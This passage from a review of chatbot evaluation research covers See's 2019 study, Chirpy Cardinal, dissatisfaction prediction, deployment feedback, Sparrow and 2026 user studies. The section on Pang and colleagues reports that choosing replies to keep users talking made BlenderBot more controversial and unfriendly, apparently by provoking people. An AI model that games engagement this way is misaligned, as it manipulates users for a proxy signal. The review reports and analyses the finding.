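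The humanness results changed most in the re-test. When asked which speaker sounded more human, judges chose the real human over the interesting chatbot only 59% of the time, despite the large gap in the original ratings. Judges reading a transcript can't test the speaker the way someone in the conversation can.

### The comparison with the ConvAI2 winner

See and colleagues report that their question-asking chatbot and the contest winner, Lost in Conversation, both had a raw engagingness score of 3.1. The winner was a version of GPT, an early 12-layer OpenAI language model, and had been trained on about 985 million words before it was trained to chat. See's much smaller network was first trained on about 79 million words.

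See is right to call the match only a rough indication of similar quality. The two studies used different raters and slightly different formats. Hugging Face's entry scored about 2.7 in the contest, well below the 3.07 of See's question-asking chatbot, yet Li and colleagues' judges split 51–49 between the two chatbots. The 52–48 results against Lost in Conversation are better evidence of rough equality, at least in short chats with people.

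### Which way of judging is best

Facebook researchers later used the pairwise method as the main human test in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020). The method let them compare a new chatbot with old conversations without collecting those conversations again.

It is not always the most sensitive method, however. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared five:

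- rating each reply
- rating a whole conversation
- choosing between two replies at every turn
- choosing between two whole conversations with people
- choosing between two self-chats

They tried the methods on three pairs of similar chatbots, and none was best on all three. When the chatbots differed in reply length, judges comparing whole conversations preferred the one with longer replies 77% of the time, but ratings of whole conversations implied a win rate of only 58%. When only one chatbot had extra training on dialogue, its win rate was 93% if judges chose at every turn and 70% if they chose between whole conversations. For a large and a small version of the same chatbot, ratings of whole conversations did slightly better than the pairwise methods.

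Smith and colleagues also found that rating whole conversations, as the 2019 study did, gave results that varied more between repeats than the other methods they checked. Scores depended heavily on the day of collection, and later replies seemed to influence the final rating more than earlier ones.

Their comparison measures sensitivity rather than accuracy. They expected one particular chatbot to win each time and favoured the methods that gave it the biggest win. A method that exaggerates the appeal of long replies would do well on this test. Judges who preferred the longer replies often mentioned "information", which was also the most common reason for preferring See's more specific chatbots. Judges who read conversations side by side may therefore favour detail for its own sake.

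Ratings of live chats can be consistent. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* describes a method whose results correlated at 0.969 when its developers repeated the experiment. But a high correlation across a range of good and bad chatbots does not guarantee that a method can distinguish two with similar scores, such as See's versions at 2.96 and 2.99.

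## From paid judges to real users and trained-in preferences, 2020 to 2026

The crowdworkers in the 2019 study were paid to talk for six turns. A Stanford team built See's next chatbot, Chirpy Cardinal, for the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition. When American users of Amazon's voice assistant said "let's chat", the system connected them to one of the competing chatbots at random. These users could leave whenever they liked and could then give a rating from 1 to 5.

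*Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020), by joint first authors Paranjape and See and their colleagues, describes the first version, which reached the final with an average rating of 3.6, within 0.1 of the highest-ranked systems. Half of the conversations ended within 2 minutes and 16 seconds, though a tenth lasted more than 12 minutes.

### How Chirpy Cardinal chose a reply

Chirpy Cardinal was a collection of smaller programs. Some followed scripts about films or music, one drew on Wikipedia, and others dealt with complaints and insults. They all ran at every turn, and the system used the reply with the highest priority. If the program that produced it had no way to continue the conversation, another program added a question or a new topic. The team could adjust how often the topic changed. Paranjape and colleagues call this an important setting in chitchat, citing the 2019 study.

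The module called Neural Chat handled everyday life and feelings. It opened with a handwritten question, such as "What do you like to do to relax?" After that, the replies came from GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. The team had trained it further on conversations in which one person describes an emotional experience and another listens sympathetically. At each turn, the module went through these steps:

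1. GPT-2 wrote 20 possible replies by random sampling. It drew each word from the smallest set of likely words that together held 90% of the probability.
2. The module threw out replies that reused an earlier three-word sequence.
3. It kept only the replies that contained a question.
4. It chose the longest of these, because longer replies tended to be more substantive and interesting.

The one exception was when fewer than a third of the 20 replies contained a question, which the team took to mean that the model could not produce a good question. The module then chose a reply without a question and handed the conversation over to another program.

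Hand-written rules therefore still controlled repetition and question-asking, two of the attributes from 2019. But the rules now filtered finished replies, and random sampling had replaced beam search.

A Neural Chat discussion contained 2.75 chatbot replies on average. The team kept discussions short because after a few turns GPT-2 would usually confuse the user by asking something that made no sense. GPT-2 did worst when users said very little, such as "okay" or "nothing".

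### Questions can tire people

The team required questions because users were unsure what to say without a clear direction. However, some questions were hard to answer. One module asked people to name things, such as a place they would love to visit, and many couldn't think of anything in the short time an Alexa device allows. Paranjape and colleagues call this "decision fatigue".

They compared three ways of raising a topic and measured how often users responded by bringing up something new:

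| What the chatbot did | Turns in which the user brought up something new |
|---|---|
| Asked a question | 26.4% |
| Made a statement | 27.2% |
| Made a statement, then asked a question | 32.8% |

The margins of error range from 1.2 to 2.7 percentage points, so the combination was clearly better. A statement such as "Mexico is one of my favorite places" gives the user an example and a moment to think. The 2019 chatbot with the best engagingness score also tended to comment before asking. The Alexa experiment supports that approach, although it measured new topics rather than enjoyment.

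The next version of Chirpy Cardinal reversed the policy on questions. In a second paper called *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, Chi, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) replaced GPT-2 with a compact version of Facebook's BlenderBot. See was again a joint first author. The new model tended to put at least one question in every reply, often on an unrelated subject such as the user's favourite colour, so the team cut every question after the first in each Neural Chat discussion.

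This version came second out of nine in the next Alexa Prize, with an average rating of 3.58, but so much else had changed that the result is weak evidence of the question limit's effect. The reversal does suggest that no single question rate suits every chatbot, since GPT-2's questions kept a discussion going while BlenderBot's diverted it.

BlenderBot also tended to say goodbye after about seven turns. Chi and colleagues traced this to its training data, in which crowdworkers had written only short conversations.

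### What real users complained about

See and Manning (2021), in *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, looked more closely at what went wrong in Neural Chat. They collected 393,841 exchanges from the first version, each consisting of the discussion so far, a reply from GPT-2 and the user's response. They counted eight kinds of response as signs of dissatisfaction:

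| Type | Example or description | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the conversation | "end the conversation please" | 3.68% |
| Asking for clarification | "what do you mean" | 2.28% |
| Offensive language | Obscene or abusive remarks | 1.54% |
| Changing the subject | "i don't want to talk about this" | 0.59% |
| Criticism | "you're bad at this" | 0.56% |
| Being misheard | "that's not what i said" | 0.24% |
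| Privacy | "none of your business" | 0.11% |
| Repetition | "you already said that" | 0.03% |

A separate classifier for any kind of dissatisfaction put the total at 11.56%. Everyone has to end the conversation eventually, so not all of this is real dissatisfaction, but See and Manning found that a request to stop was a strong sign that the last reply had been poor.

To find the causes, an expert annotator examined 100 randomly chosen exchanges without seeing how the user had responded. In 53 of them, GPT-2's reply contained at least one error. The errors included ignoring the user (20 exchanges), referring to something the user had never said (17), making a strange or unfounded assumption (15), and asking for information the user had already given (12).

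Some of these errors were hard to avoid. The user's words were unclear in 22 of the 100 exchanges, for example because of background noise or faulty speech recognition, and in 12 the user was already dissatisfied. Among the 69 exchanges with neither problem, the error rate was still 46.4%.

Only 8 of the 53 errors drew an immediate complaint. Some users corrected the chatbot instead, and one explained cleaning a room as "you pick things up and put them away". Users can therefore leave many mistakes unreported, which is a serious problem for using complaints to measure quality.

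The annotator also examined 100 exchanges for each type of dissatisfaction, and See and Manning used a regression to estimate which errors predicted each type. Users tolerated repetition least. It significantly predicted six of the eight types, more than any other error did. This agrees with the 2019 ratings, where reducing repetition brought the largest gain. The newer evidence is only correlational, since nobody varied the amount of repetition, but it comes from unpaid users and a different model.

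Users who were already dissatisfied were more likely to respond to the chatbot's errors with criticism, abuse or a request to stop. They were also more likely to be abusive even when the chatbot's reply was good.

Users were more likely to raise privacy objections after the chatbot repeated itself, but these objections had no significant link to its errors overall. Some users talked openly about their feelings, while others answered "What are you up to today?" with "are you spying on me". Users were more comfortable with questions about hobbies, pets and friends than with questions about emotions, partners or older relatives. The 2019 study could hardly have detected this drawback of asking questions, because its crowdworkers were playing invented characters and had little privacy of their own to protect.

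### Predicting a complaint before it happens

See and Manning then used the complaints to choose better replies. Their method has three stages.

An annotator labelled 3,240 user responses by hand. For any other response, a program first checked for common complaint phrases. If it found none, it looked up the seven most similar labelled responses and used the share that expressed dissatisfaction as the new response's score, so two out of seven gave 0.29.

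**Training.** The researchers trained a second language model to predict this score from the discussion and the chatbot's reply alone, before the user had responded. Training minimised the average squared error:

loss = average of (predicted dissatisfaction − labelled dissatisfaction)²

**Choosing.** GPT-2 wrote 20 replies, and the predictor picked the one with the lowest predicted dissatisfaction.

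In the test, an expert compared the predictor's choice with a random one of the other 19 replies, without knowing which was which. The test covered 270 discussions in which the user had been clear and was not already dissatisfied. The expert preferred the predictor's choice in 46.3% of cases and the random reply in 35.6%, with no preference in the rest.

See and Manning report a p-value of 0.03. Their percentages correspond to 125 wins and 96 losses, which give 0.03 on a one-sided test but about 0.06 on a two-sided test. The evidence is therefore borderline, and it rests on one person's judgement. The test also used a weak baseline, a random reply. It did not compare the predictor with Neural Chat's existing rule, which chose the longest reply containing a question, or try the predictor on live users.

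The predictor's main weakness was that it relied heavily on the user's earlier mood, having partly learned that annoyed users tend to stay annoyed. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.30 with the labels, compared with 0.25 for a version that received only the discussion so far and 0.23 for one that received only the chatbot's reply. In the random sample of 100 exchanges, the full predictor's output had a correlation of 0.26 with earlier dissatisfaction but only 0.02 with the presence of an error.

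See and Manning suggest that the predictor could still pick better replies because the mood is the same for all 20 candidates, so only differences between the replies can affect the ranking. The predictor detected some of these differences, especially in the questions. "What happened?" and "What are you doing?" tended to lead to more dissatisfaction, while "Did you have fun?" tended to lead to less. Choosing more cheerful questions could reduce complaints without making the chatbot any better at reasoning.

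### Learning from what users do next

In 2019, researchers chose the settings and then asked people to rate the results. With the complaint predictor, they began choosing replies based on users' reactions. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, took this further with BlenderBot, using 3.1 million of its replies to the public. Two of the team, Roller and Weston, had worked on the 2019 study.

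Pang and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict different reactions, such as whether the user would reply at all, write a long message or sound joyful. BlenderBot wrote 20 candidates, and a classifier picked the one most likely to get the desired reaction. Crowdworkers compared the choices with ordinary BlenderBot replies, and another language model labelled how the replies behaved:

| How the reply was chosen | Wins minus losses | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
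|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Most probable of the 20 | +3.0 points | 43.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| User likely to reply | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User likely to write 20 words or more | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User likely to sound joyful and write 5 words or more | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Favouring replies that kept the user talking made BlenderBot more controversial and unfriendly, and crowdworkers liked it no better. Pang and colleagues suggest that it was provoking people into replying again. They had cited See and Manning for the idea that a user who keeps talking is probably satisfied, but their own results show that this is unreliable. Favouring replies that drew long messages from users produced replies that people preferred, but that were also more often unfriendly. Favouring replies that drew joyful messages halved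 the share of controversial replies.

Nobody had set a higher question rate, but every signal from people's reactions that Pang and colleagues tested increased the share of replies that sought information, in one case to 60%. Part of the increase came from the selection process itself, since simply choosing the most probable reply raised the share to 43%. The researchers recognise that extra questions aren't always welcome, and propose releasing the new model and collecting fresh reactions to correct any excess.

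### Sparrow and rules judged one at a time

The complaint predictor and Pang's classifiers only choose among replies a chatbot has already written, whereas preference training changes the chatbot itself. People judge its replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

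DeepMind used this approach for Sparrow, a chatbot for answering questions and finding information. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese et al., 2022), which See co-authored, describes Sparrow.

If the only question is "Which reply is better?", one rater may choose the more helpful reply and another the less harmful one, and their answers don't show why. Glaese and colleagues therefore broke good behaviour down into 23 plain-language rules and asked raters about each rule separately. They used the judgements to train two kinds of reward model, one that predicts which reply people will prefer and one that predicts whether a reply breaks a particular rule. They used both in reinforcement learning, so a reply that people liked could still score lower for breaking a rule. When people deliberately tried to make the finished chatbot break the rules, they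 succeeded 8% of the time.

Like Sparrow, the 2019 study split the quality of a conversation into separate questions. In 2019 the answers were used only to measure finished chatbots, whereas in Sparrow they became part of the training. See co-authored both papers, but that does not make the earlier one the source of preference training, or even of Sparrow's rules.

### What dissatisfies users now

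In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) collected ratings from 776 ten-minute conversations with seven voice assistants. The participants were native English speakers in the United States. A fifth of the conversations were open chat, and the rest involved a goal or a practical task such as booking a flight.

The complaints were mostly about how the system spoke. Among dissatisfied participants, 42.8% complained of robotic speech, 18.8% of a stilted flow and 17.2% of long-windedness. Only 8.7% mentioned poor speech recognition. Gan and colleagues do not list repetition or too many questions, the main worries of 2019, among the leading complaints.

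Some of this is about the assistants' voices rather than their words. Five of the seven used the same separate text-to-speech program, which may have caused the robotic sound. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

The ratings are also relevant to the 2019 gap between enjoyment and humanness. All seven assistants scored lower for naturalness than for overall satisfaction. The best, GPT-4o-audio-preview, got 4.37 out of 6 for naturalness and 4.98 overall. Naturalness also had the weakest correlation with overall satisfaction, at 0.63, compared with 0.78 for how well the assistant helped people achieve their goals. People can be satisfied with an assistant that sounds unnatural, as long as it is useful. Unlike in a Turing test, the participants knew they were talking to a machine and were not asked to tell it apart from a person.

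Dissatisfaction can be hard to detect in text chats. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program could pick out the user messages that followed a dissatisfying reply. They used 107 English conversations with ChatGPT from a 2024 dataset, in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% followed a marked reply.

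On their measure, random guessing would score 17.8 and a perfect program 100. The best score was 33.2, from a small language model that received the user's latest two messages. GPT-5.1 scored 25.9 with the latest message alone, and 19.9 when it also received the reply the user was responding to. Saito and colleagues suggest that it labelled ordinary changes of topic as annoyance.

See and Manning's classifier had scored 78.7 on the same kind of measure, but its task was easier. Its labels came from an annotator who could recognise the complaint in the text, and the researchers had deliberately collected many complaints. The ChatGPT users often expressed their dissatisfaction much less explicitly. One dissatisfied user wrote only "SHORTER". Another, who had already asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, followed an unsatisfactory list with "5 more".
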